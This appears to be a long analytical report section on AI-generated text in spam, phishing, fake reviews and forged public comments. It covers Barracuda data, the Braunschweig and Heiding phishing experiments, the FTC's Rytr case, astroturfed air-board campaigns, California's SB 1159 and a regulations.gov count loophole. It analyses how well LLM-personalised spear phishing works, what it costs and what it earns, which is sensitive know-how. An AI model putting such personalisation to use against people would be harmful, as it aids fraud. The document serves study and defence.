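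Some of the spam emails were rewordings of one message. Barracuda compares this to A/B testing, in which a marketer sends two versions of an advert and keeps the one that more people click. The emails are weak evidence that the spammers compared results, because a spammer who only wanted to get past filters for repeated text would send the same variants. Storm's owners varied their templates in 2008 to get past such filters.

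All the emails came from the filters of one company, Barracuda, whose customers are organisations, and most of the recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken. AI's share could be different in spam sent to private accounts or in other languages. The sample also leaves out every spam email that Barracuda failed to detect. If AI-written spam gets past filters more often because it is more polished, AI's share of the spam that people see is higher than 51%.

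Barracuda sells protection against such emails, so it has a reason to exaggerate AI's share, but if it had wanted to frighten customers, it would probably have reported more than 14%.

### Why fraudsters used AI less than spammers

If LLMs help most where errors don't matter, spammers should use them more than people who commit business email compromise do. A pill advert can say almost anything, but someone posing as a supplier has to get the names and the invoice right. In *The Deepfake Scam Era Is Upon Us. Here's How to Get Ready* (Craig, 2026), Asaf Cidon, a Columbia professor who worked on the study, says that criminals often break into a company's network first and study its finances, reporting lines and current deals to make the email plausible.

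The gap between 51% and 14% therefore fits the argument from error tolerance, but I don't think it is strong evidence for it. Fraudsters seem to use models mostly to polish their writing, which doesn't require factual accuracy from the model. Someone who already has the right names can also check a three-sentence email in a few seconds, so any details the model made up would cause little trouble.

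A simpler explanation is the number of messages each sender needs. A spammer who needs thousands of differently worded messages saves a lot of work by generating them with AI, while a fraudster who sends a dozen emails a week saves perhaps an hour. Writing is also a small part of the fraudster's job compared with the research Cidon describes.

Part of the gap may come from the measurement. Both percentages are lower limits, and detectors generally do worse on short texts, as fraudulent requests often are short. Suppose the detector caught 90% of AI-written spam but only half of AI-written fraud emails. The true shares would then be about 57% and 28%, a ratio of two to one instead of nearly four to one. The study also counted emails, not senders, so a few big spammers who adopted AI could have raised the spam figure substantially.

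Spam and business email compromise differ in both volume and the need for accuracy, which makes them a poor pair for telling the explanations apart. Two other kinds of email would be more useful:

| Kind of email | AI use if error tolerance decides | AI use if volume decides |
|---|---|---|
| Pill advert, sent in bulk | High | High |
| Fake invoice sent in bulk, each naming the recipient's real supplier | Low | High |
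| Vague investment offer, sent to a dozen people | High | Low |
| Request for a transfer that mentions a current deal, sent to one person | Low | Low |

A security company could sort its archive this way, and count campaigns as well as messages. Newer data would also help. If error tolerance explains the gap, fraudsters should catch up with spammers as models become more reliable, whereas greater reliability gives a fraudster who sends few emails no more reason to automate them. Fraudsters' use of AI was already rising by April 2025, though more slowly than spammers'. But better models can also research victims, which would attract fraudsters for reasons other than reliability.

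The share of emails written with AI is a poor measure of who gains from it. Barracuda estimated that spear phishing, in which the sender tailors each message to its recipient, accounts for 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. Cidon estimates that business email compromise costs American companies billions of dollars a year. Using AI to improve a small number of these messages could be worth more to criminals than using it to write half of the world's spam adverts for pills.

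### An experiment on 7,700 university staff

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, tested whether AI makes people more likely to click a phishing link, which Barracuda's archive can't show. The researchers ran the test on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany and presented the results in August 2026. The university already sent its staff harmless phishing emails as security training, and the researchers built their experiment into that programme. Anyone who clicked a link landed on a page explaining how to recognise such messages.

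Some staff got the same generic email as everyone else in their group, written by either a person or a model. Others got an email that an automated system or a researcher had personalised using public information about them.

| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
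| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(The 10.0% is a share of emails sent. As a share of emails delivered, like the other rows, it is 10.4%.)

The two generic emails together had a click rate of 3.9%, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance, so AI writing alone brought no visible increase in clicks. This isn't a clean test of wording, because the human-written email was about a password and the AI-written one was an invitation to a survey. If anything, the setup favoured the AI-written email, because a person had chosen it from three drafts, and staff might have recognised the human-written one, which resembled messages from earlier training.

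Personalisation made a much bigger difference, but the averages exaggerate it. Only people with some public information could receive a personalised email, and most of the generic emails went to people without any. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Public information about the recipient | Personalised by AI | Generic, AI-written | Generic, human-written |
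|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| A medium amount | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | – | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Among people with public information, generic emails had an average click rate of about 5.9%, so AI personalisation multiplied the click rate by roughly 1.8, not 2.6. Even the lower estimate is uncertain, because each generic figure in the first three rows comes from only about 100 people.

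Oddly, the people in the third row, about whom the system knew most, were the least likely to click, and personalisation hardly helped with them. When Czybik and colleagues compared the texts, they found that a model with more material tended to paraphrase it and drift off topic, so fewer concrete details survived into the email. They measured shared words rather than accuracy, and people with long public profiles may be warier of strangers. Still, the loss of detail as an explanation fits the success of the human-written emails, whose author worked from the same kind of public information.

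That author was a senior researcher with expertise in phishing who spent seven minutes on each person. Only 99 emails were delivered, so the true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's 10%.

The AI was far cheaper, at about three cents per email and 29 cents per click. A human-written email that takes seven minutes costs $2.33 at a wage of $20 an hour, or nearly $10 per click. A criminal targeting one particular executive would still do better to write the email personally, but one who would accept any account at the university would choose the AI. Clicks also don't always lead to theft. By the reasoning Herley applied to Nigerian scams, a better email could even waste a scammer's time on people who will never pay.

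### Why a smaller experiment had AI level with experts

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, got a very different result from 101 volunteers:

| Email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Adapted from ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| The same, with a person checking and correcting | 56% |

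The article came out in February 2026, but its four click rates had already appeared in a 2024 preprint of the same experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*.

Much of the difference between 54% and 10% probably comes from the recipients. The volunteers had signed up through flyers and university mailing lists for a $5 gift card and had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails", so a strange message did not surprise them. The staff in Braunschweig had just been warned about phishing and told to delete anything suspicious. Even the adapted spam did about three times as well with the volunteers as the generic emails did in Braunschweig.

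The AI also had an easier job because volunteers had stated their university and field when they signed up, which helped it find the right person. Heiding and colleagues used leading commercial models of 2024, while Czybik and colleagues used small models that could run on their own computers. In a small informal trial, a commercial model produced better profiles than the small ones.

The experts faced a harder task than the human author in Braunschweig. They wrote one email for everyone in their group, about a research project broad enough to interest people in many fields, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. The finding that AI matched experts therefore means that its individual emails did as well as one good general email written by people. In the Braunschweig experiment, both the human and the AI wrote individual emails, and the human's did much better.

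The tie is even less informative because the groups were small and some of the emails had a technical fault. Each group had about 25 people, so one click was worth four percentage points, and the AI's true rate could plausibly lie between 36% and 71%. A formatting error also changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Of the people who received those, 8 clicked (72%), compared with 5 of the other 13 (38%). A formatting error is unlikely to have nearly doubled the click rate, so the difference is probably due to the small number of people.

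There is some evidence that AI was catching up. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier experiment with 112 participants, AI-written emails drew clicks from 30 to 44% of recipients, compared with 69 to 79% for emails designed with an expert method. By 2024 the researchers judged that 71% of the AI's emails needed no changes, up from 25% the year before. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

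### False offers with accurate details

In both experiments, AI had a larger effect when some of the facts had to be right. It made little difference to generic emails but helped when the email matched the recipient's work. About 40% of the volunteers who got an AI-written email and explained their reaction said the personalisation made them trust it. About 20% of the expert group mentioned personalisation, and nobody in the spam group did.

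This fits poorly with the claim that LLMs help most where accuracy matters little. Phishers can lie about who they are and why they are writing, but the details about the recipient usually have to be right. A biologist, for example, is unlikely to click on an invitation that praises her work on bridges. The AI in Heiding and colleagues' experiment found enough correct information in 88% of cases, found the right person but little useful information in 8%, and described somebody else in 4%.

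A 4% error rate would be alarming in a hospital, but for a phisher it means wasting about one email in 25. Each wasted email costs a few cents, unless the recipient reports it and alerts everyone else. A phisher needs accurate details in most messages but can tolerate a mistake in any single one. People who argue that phishing tolerates errors usually consider the text as a whole and overlook that both are true.

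Checking the details can also be quick. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes to research and write an email by hand, and an average of 2 minutes 41 seconds to review and correct the AI's version. Reviewing was about 12.5 times as fast, which is above the range Musser assumed for propaganda. The 34-minute figure comes from only four emails, but reviewing was understandably fast because they mainly had to confirm that the AI had found the right person.

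Neither experiment tested accuracy directly. A conference invitation may attract more clicks than a password warning whether or not its details are accurate. A better test would send some people an invitation with accurate details and others the same invitation with plausible but wrong ones.

The financial gain is even less certain. Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. They had no data on how many clicks lead to a theft, so they used the rates at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers. Assuming a middling rate of 2.35%, $136 per victim and pay at the global average, the fully automated method would earn $98 an hour more than an ordinary job. Replacing the volunteers' 54% with Braunschweig's 10.4% lowers this to about $15. Neither figure includes the work that follows a click or the cost of developing the system.

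### What still stops these emails

The university's filter in Braunschweig, which looks for suspicious text, flagged only one of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues tested on it. They had arranged for the filter to let their emails through when they measured click rates, so those rates assume delivery. The filter could have caught many more emails after learning the sender names they shared, but this would help only a campaign's later recipients.

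LLMs may be better filters. Heiding and colleagues asked two models how suspicious each email looked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught all 51 AI-written emails from the experiment, while GPT-4o caught only 15%. Across 363 phishing emails of all kinds, Claude caught 97%. Its only misses were ordinary phishing emails from online databases.

Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A model that wrongly flags one legitimate email in ten would still raise no false alarms in about 15% of such tests, and it would wrongly flag about six emails a day for an office worker who gets 60 legitimate ones. Screening cost between $3 and $9 per thousand emails, which a company can easily afford if false alarms really are rare.

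Czybik and colleagues expect some people to click despite training and filters, and put more weight on limiting the damage. Their recommendations include asking for a second proof of identity at every important login and giving each account access only to what its owner needs. They also suggest publishing fewer unnecessary personal details, but their results on this are mixed, because people with a little public information clicked far more often than those with a lot.

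Cidon advised Craig to hang up on a suspicious phone call and ring back on a different number, and the same approach works for emailed payment requests. The finance chief can ring the supplier on a number already on file, and then it doesn't matter how well the email was written or who wrote it.

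## Fake reviews and fake constituents, 2024 to 2026

A review of a vacuum cleaner is useful only if the reviewer has used it, and a shopper can't call the reviewer to check. Similarly, a politician who counts letters from constituents assumes that the people whose names are on the letters agreed to send them.

Honest people as well as frauds can use an LLM to write reviews and letters. A perfect AI-text detector would therefore flag a true review if a customer with shaky English had asked a chatbot to tidy up her three sentences about a vacuum cleaner she owns. It would also miss ten fake reviews that a seller typed under invented names without using AI.

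### How many reviews are AI-written

The available estimates of AI-written reviews on large review sites are low. In 2024 the Transparency Company, which looks for fake reviews, analysed 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services. It judged nearly 14% of them likely to be fake, and was highly confident that AI had written all or part of 2.3 million, or about 3%. Even if all 2.3 million were fake, they would be less than a quarter of the roughly 10 million likely fakes.

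Pangram, whose detector several of the web studies used, reported a similar share in 2025. It examined nearly 30,000 Amazon reviews of 500 best-selling products and classed 3% as AI-generated. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews, about a third of the flagged reviews would be mistakes. Both companies sell AI detection, and both figures are more than a year old, from a period when AI use was growing.

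About 93% of the AI-written reviews in Pangram's sample carried Amazon's "verified purchase" label, which means Amazon had a record of the sale. Many of those reviews may have come from real customers who wanted help with the writing, but some sellers refund buyers who post praise, and those buyers get the label too. The AI-written reviews gave five stars more often than the human ones (74% against 59%). That is consistent with paid praise, but it doesn't show which reviews were paid for.

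Readers can't reliably tell AI-written reviews from human ones. In *The Turing Test of Online Reviews* (2024), Balázs Kovács of Yale paid people for correctly distinguishing GPT-4's reviews from human ones. They often mistook each for the other, but more often took AI reviews for human ones. The AI-text detectors he tried also failed to tell them apart. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) found that people recognised fake product reviews 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing and close to the result Max Weiss got with GPT-2's Medicaid comments. LLMs did no better. People were sceptical of glowing reviews and more easily fooled by fake negative ones.

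These experiments tested only the text of reviews, but a review site can also check when an account was opened, what it bought and what else it has posted. The experiments do show that a fake reviewer no longer needs to write well. A mistake does the reviewer little harm unless it reveals that nobody tried the product, for example by praising the pockets on a shirt that has none.

### The FTC's rule and the Rytr case

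The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a rule against fake reviews in August 2024, and it took effect on 21 October. Mintz's *FTC Cracks Down on AI-Generated Fake Reviews* (2024) explains that the rule prohibits buying, selling and spreading fake reviews, along with certain reviews by company insiders and the suppression of negative reviews. It has no special requirements for AI but applies to AI-generated reviews like any others. It therefore covers a seller who posts fake reviews under ten invented names, but not a customer who uses AI to write an honest review of a vacuum cleaner.

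People who knowingly violate the rule face civil penalties of up to $51,744 per violation, according to Mondaq's *FTC Finalizes Rule Banning Fake Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). That maximum would pay for more than 10,000 fake reviews at $5 each. Whether it deters anyone depends on how likely they are to be penalised. If the FTC imposed the maximum on one fake review in 100,000, the expected penalty would be about 52 cents per review, which is less than writing one used to cost but far more than generating one with a model costs.

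A month after announcing the rule, the FTC took action against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with a "Testimonial & Review" feature. The FTC alleged that the feature turned a few words of input into detailed reviews, including specifics the user had never supplied, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. Rytr settled by agreeing to a consent order that barred it from offering such a service. The commission had approved the case by three votes to two, with Andrew Ferguson voting against it.

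By December 2025 Ferguson was chairman, and he and one other Republican were the only sitting commissioners, as Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports. On 22 December they set aside the Rytr order. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told the FTC to review its past orders and seek changes to any that unduly burdened AI innovation. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the commission reasoned that the alleged facts didn't break the law on unfair and deceptive practices, and that the order brought consumers no benefit to justify its burden.

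The dispute was over whether a toolmaker should be held responsible for what its customers might do. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the objection to condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". A subscriber could generate a draft review of a product she owned, correct the details and post something true. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) interprets the decision as ruling out cases based mainly on speculation that users will misuse a tool.

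The case for the original order is that Rytr's feature could make a review fake by inventing details the reviewer may not have experienced, such as how a shampoo affected her dog. Correcting her grammar would not do that. It is also hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to need 10,000 reviews. But a general chatbot will also write a review on request, so removing one company's feature could only have slightly inconvenienced fraudsters.

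The rule on fake reviews stayed in effect. Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* quotes the FTC's promise to keep pursuing those who "use AI to violate the law". But the people who post or buy fake reviews are much harder to find than a software company.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

On 6 June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District met to vote on two rules about gas furnaces and water heaters. The district regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Takemura explains in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the rules would not have banned gas heaters. They would have set manufacturers a target for electric heat pumps of 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and charged them $50 to $500 for each gas appliance. The district estimated that the cleaner air would save about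 2,500 lives.

The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, though most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments. It then rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

The emails came through CiviClick, a company in Washington, DC, that recruits people to a cause and sends messages to officials in their names. It advertises itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The *Los Angeles Times* exposed the campaign in February 2026. Its investigation, reprinted by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, reports that Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had taken credit for the campaign in a sponsored magazine article. Klink would not tell the newspaper who had paid for it. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the gas utility that opposed the rules,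 but that doesn't prove Sempra funded the emails.

The number of emails and some of their contents made the district's staff suspicious. One message thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Several messages supposedly from different people came from the same CiviClick address, although a platform that sends letters for real supporters might also send them from one address.

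The district's cybersecurity team then wrote to 172 of the people named. Two of the five who replied confirmed that they had sent a message, and the other three said they knew nothing about it.

Five replies, three of them denials, are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were forged. If everyone who didn't reply had sent a message, 3 of the 172 were forged, or 1.7%. If none of them had, 170 were forged, or 99%. Across the whole campaign, that range runs from about 350 forged emails to nearly all of them. The district said it could reach no definitive conclusion. Writing to all 20,000 people would have brought in about 580 replies at the same rate. That would be far more informative, though people who never heard of the campaign may be more or less likely to reply than people who joined it.

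CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described an ordinary recruitment drive in which the company contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. If each sender wrote one message, about 4% of those contacted responded. That is roughly the rate at which staff in Braunschweig clicked on generic phishing emails, so it isn't implausibly high.

He also denied that the company had used AI in this campaign, but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. The district never established who or what wrote the emails. Its staff found them suspect after studying language patterns and metadata, but did not definitively conclude that AI had generated them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your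 Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

Others often left out this uncertainty when they retold the story. Associations of California's cities and counties told state legislators that a consultant had used AI tools to generate 20,000 emails and that "many" of the supposed senders had denied involvement, though only three were known to have done so.

It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said the platform had "made the ultimate difference", but he had an interest in praising the service. Almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. The US attorney in Los Angeles had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. About 250 people joined the meeting to argue for or against the rules,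 and many opponents were worried about cost. Two members would have had to vote the other way to change the result.

The rules went back to a committee, and by March 2026 the district had set no date to reconsider them. In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the campaign. The next month, 22 state and local officials asked the attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate that campaign and a second one, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. Takemura found that no formal investigation had begun by mid-March.

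### The Bay Area emails

The second campaign had far fewer emails, but the evidence of forgery is better. Board members of the Bay Area Air District, which regulates air pollution around San Francisco, received emails asking for more study of the economic effects of the district's rules. The district already carries out such studies. The emails came through Speak4, another platform that advertises its AI. They were sent on behalf of a coalition organised by the Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron.

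A watchdog organisation obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. According to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents’ Identities*, the *San Francisco Chronicle* contacted people named in the emails and confirmed that at least ten had not agreed to send one. "This was forged," said Anthony Clewis, of San Pablo. "I never wrote the letter."

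At least 12% of these emails were therefore sent without consent, a much firmer minimum than the 1.7% in Southern California. Green (2026) says in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that none of the 85 came from concerned locals, but the *Chronicle*'s published finding covered only ten.

In the spring of 2026 the district's staff recommended a one-year delay to a rule that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes, and the Council claimed victory. Green also found that Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 between April and June. The Council did not answer her questions about what the money was for. The payment is weak evidence that Chevron funded the emails, because the *Chronicle* had reported on them in March, before the money was given.

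### What AI could have added

Using people's names without permission is older than LLMs, as the net neutrality comments of 2017 showed, and a model doesn't supply the names.

Generative AI can supply the text, but in these two campaigns that would have saved little money. At Musser's average of 44 cents for a short human-written post, 20,000 different messages would cost $8,800, and the 85 Bay Area emails would cost $37. Even if a letter to a board member takes ten times as long to write as a post, the emails would cost only $374, which a business group could easily afford.

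Variety is the more valuable thing a model offers, because it makes a campaign harder to recognise than one that repeats a form letter. CiviClick's website, for example, advertises AI "message assistance" for custom letters.

Varied wording can also serve people who have agreed to write. Someone worried about the price of a new water heater may not know how to explain this to a regulator, and software can help her. The public argument about both California campaigns has tended to confuse whether a model wrote the emails with whether the people named in them consented. Proving that a model wrote an email would not settle whether the person consented, but CiviClick's records presumably could, by showing when and how each named person agreed.

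Replying to an email can reveal that the named sender didn't write it, and is easier than studying the prose. In 2025 two North Carolina county commissioners received emails supporting a gas pipeline, also sent through CiviClick, and replied as they would to any constituent. The people named as senders said they had sent nothing and didn't know what the commissioners were talking about.

### California's new law

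The Southern California case prompted a bill, SB 1159, which State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced in February 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records final votes of 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate. The governor signed the bill on 30 September.

GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) sets out the law's three main provisions. AI systems do not count as a "person" or "member of the public" under the state's main laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking. Nobody may knowingly use AI to make it falsely appear that a human being contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own letters and requests, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

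The first change may do very little. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) observed that no agency was treating AI systems as people, which made the bill's effect unclear. The ban on faking a person's participation is more useful because it targets the deception itself, but it applies only if the forger used AI. If CiviClick's denial is true, its emails would fall outside this ban even if every name was forged, though other laws on impersonation might still cover them. The section containing the ban sets no penalty of its own.

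Agencies may check for AI using "disclosure verification tools", which an earlier state law requires large AI developers to provide. The committee describes these tools as detecting AI-generated images, audio and video, but comments to regulators are nearly always text.

Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill, arguing that officials could not tell whether a comment came from AI without prying into the sender's life. California's open meetings law lets people comment anonymously or under an alias. The groups also feared that a council could dismiss an inconvenient request by declaring that AI had written it, and pointed out that agencies could already push back against excessive records requests. The amendment protecting people's own use of AI came after these objections but addresses them only in part, because officials still have to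 judge what volume is ordinary. Normal reporting can exceed an ordinary volume, for example when a reporter uses software to send the same records request to 400 cities.

The legislature also cited Objector, a British service that scans planning applications for grounds to object and then writes the letters. A couple in Kent built it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a development near their home. Such letters may overwhelm a planning office, but they aren't astroturfing, because the customers are real people with real objections.

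### A comment count that anyone could change

Most federal agencies collect comments on proposed rules through the website regulations.gov, which displays the number received. Until September 2026, anyone could add thousands to that number with a single comment. The form asked people who attached a file whether it contained comments from more than one person and, if so, how many. The question was meant for files such as petitions with thousands of signatures. But *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) explains that the site accepted any number from 1 to 999,999 and added it to the total.

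In a test on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, the displayed comment count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. In 2017, the broadband industry paid $4.2 million for a campaign that generated 8.5 million comments. The regulator in that case uses its own website, but on regulations.gov, nine forms could have added more than 8.5 million to the displayed count at no cost.

Journalists had relied on the number when they reported that a proposal on federal grants had drawn 500,000 comments. The true figure was about 164,000, which was still exceptionally large. Nobody has shown who inflated the number or whether they did so deliberately.

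Marcum and Haddad published their finding in July 2026. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September and gave the count a clearer description six days later. It did not correct the old totals. To see whether other counts were wrong, Marcum and Haddad compared comments received with comments posted for 300 randomly chosen proposals. Most matched closely, with a few striking exceptions:

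| Proposal | Received | Posted |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management (the test) | 1,037,743 | 4,477 |
| Maintenance order for one aircraft model | 656,575 | 4 |
| Federal grants | 496,606 | 164,654 |
| Payment of copyright royalties through a government website | 91,510 | 0 |

A gap can have an innocent cause, such as the Environmental Protection Agency's frequent practice of posting one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. But technical orders about a single aircraft usually get a handful of comments, and Marcum and Haddad could think of no innocent explanation for 656,575 comments.

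This is the extreme case of error tolerance. The person who typed the number needed no text beyond one attachment, let alone accurate or plausible text, so an LLM would have added nothing.

### Substance, volume and proposals for reform

The inflated totals should not have affected the rules. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on federal rulemaking, does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments. Agencies should weigh the substance of the different arguments, so one letter showing that a proposal rests on a faulty measurement should count for more than 100,000 letters expressing displeasure.

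A large number of comments still attracts press coverage, which can put pressure on the politicians who oversee an agency. The number may matter more directly to a body such as the South Coast board, which is not a federal agency and has elected politicians among its members. Their future depends partly on what voters want, so they have a reason to count letters regardless of their content.

The number of public comments to agencies was growing long before ChatGPT. Marcum and Paine found that agencies published an average of 46,000 comments a year on regulations.gov from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. A few controversial proposals account for most of them. Some of the early growth came from agencies moving to the site, and the figures don't measure how many comments AI wrote.

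The South Coast district is considering a secure comment portal and human verification for every submission. According to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026), Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that other agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that might be AI-generated. Such screening would penalise people who had AI help with their writing and would miss forged comments written from a template.

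Checking the sender deals with forged names more directly. An agency could email each named person a link and count only confirmed comments. Clewis would then have heard about the letter sent in his name before the board did. But a forger who controls thousands of email addresses could confirm all the comments automatically, and some honest people would never click. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, suggested to *Planning Magazine* that agencies ask for no more than a ZIP code, because heavier checks raise fears about leaked data. That protects privacy but wouldn't stop a forger with a stolen list of names and addresses, which would include ZIP codes.

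On 26 October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, published a request for views on how agencies process public comments. If agencies judge comments by their substance, a single invented expert, like the social worker in Weiss's Medicaid comments, could mislead them more than 20,000 form letters could. Any advice the Conference gives will have to address this weakness.

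## Trust in platforms and what the platforms did, 2023 to 2026

AI-generated text can damage an online discussion even if nobody believes it. Genuine posts may get lost among the generated ones, and readers may begin to doubt what real people write. People accused of wrongdoing can dismiss true evidence as fake, and contributors may stop posting. Researchers have measured some of these harms in experiments, but others are supported by little more than expressions of worry.

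### Readers' suspicion of each other

Surveys show that many people worry about what is true online, but they don't show that generated text has increased that worry. The Reuters Institute's yearly *Digital News Report*, which covers dozens of countries, found that 56% of people were concerned about telling true from false online in 2023, 59% in 2024 and 58% in 2025. Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 76% of Americans thought it very or extremely important to be able to tell whether AI had made a picture, video or text, and that about half had little or no confidence that they could.

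In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into groups of five to talk online about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income, for ten minutes each. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four AI tools. Afterwards, participants said which other participants they thought had used AI.

| Tool available to the group | Participants who used it at least once | Participants whom others believed to be using AI |
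|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.8% |
| Chatbot to consult | 94.4% | 38.9% |
| Feedback on drafts | 74.8% | 39.1% |
| Ideas for starting a comment | 71.7% | 37.7% |
| Suggested replies | 64.3% | 43.6% |

The tools roughly tripled people's suspicion that others were using them, though people still underestimated how many were. In the chatbot groups, only 13 to 16% of comments directly overlapped with the chatbot's text, so many of the people suspected had presumably written their own words.

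All four tools made comments longer and drew more dislikes. With the chatbot, the average comment grew from about 19 words to 29, and participants found the discussion less informative. The ideas for starting a comment spread the talking more evenly and made replies more likely, but lowered the perceived quality. The study used short chats between strangers, and everyone in a tool group had a reminder on their own screen that the others might be using AI. Suspicion could be weaker on a real platform, where no such reminder prompts it, or stronger after years of seeing slop.

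Suspicion can also hurt people who don't use AI. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles written by humans and attributed some of them to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. If that holds elsewhere, suspicion does the most damage on sites where readers expect some posts to be AI-generated and can't tell which.

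### Crowding out human posts

Many platforms now have such a mixture. In July 2026 Pangram, the AI-detection company, published its estimates for posts of at least 250 words, which kaztaira (2026), in *「35％がAI製」ネット新規ページで米調査*, compares:

| Platform | Fully AI-generated | AI-assisted | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 40.5% | 4.3% | 55.2% |
| X | 24.1% | 23.2% | 52.7% |
| Substack | 10.0% | 11.9% | 78.1% |

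These figures are shares of long posts and don't show how much of what people read is generated. A generated post displaces a human one only if the platform shows it to someone who would otherwise have seen the human one, and none of the studies cited here measured how often that happens.

Adding AI agents to a discussion can also make people's posts more varied. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, ran nine discussion threads with 221 students over four days. The share of participants who got no reply was 63% in threads without AI, 27% in threads with ordinary AI agents and 21% in threads with agents that had invented personalities. Much of this difference probably came from the agents' own replies. More surprisingly, the average similarity in meaning between the students' posts fell from 0.40 to about 0.30.

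The agents did not add variety themselves. When Chakraborty and colleagues had them continue real Reddit discussions without people, the agents' comments had an average similarity of 0.54, or 0.46 with invented personalities, compared with 0.23 for the original human comments. Perhaps the agents' questions prompted students to say things they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

A few agents that answer neglected posts have little in common with a spam network, so this experiment is weak evidence that bulk text is harmless. The agents with personalities also often told invented personal stories. Members of r/ChangeMyView objected strongly when the Zurich researchers' undisclosed accounts did the same.

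Travis Lloyd and colleagues at Cornell interviewed 15 volunteer Reddit moderators, who worried about falling quality and found rules against AI text hard to enforce. Their ways of spotting it were slow and unreliable, though agreeing on clear rules with members had limited the disruption somewhat. The interviews can help explain how moderators' work has changed, but they can't show how much generated text Reddit has or how many members it drove away.

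Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, held six-hour workshops with 43 experts on scams, harassment, elections, extremism and child safety. The experts expected attackers to outpace existing defences at first and defenders to gain better tools later. *How Generative AI Makes Content Moderation Both Harder and Easier*, by Dhamani and Engler, gives an example of such a tool. A platform with a new rule against inciting violence would once have needed people to label thousands of posts to train a filter, but it can now adapt an LLM with a handful of labelled posts. The workshops recorded only the experts' expectations, and most of the team who ran them work at Google, which owns YouTube and sells AI.

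### The liar's dividend

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the phrase "liar's dividend" to legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, who published it in 2019. When any recording might be fake, people can deny real recordings of what they said, and the more common others think fakes are, the more believable the denial is.

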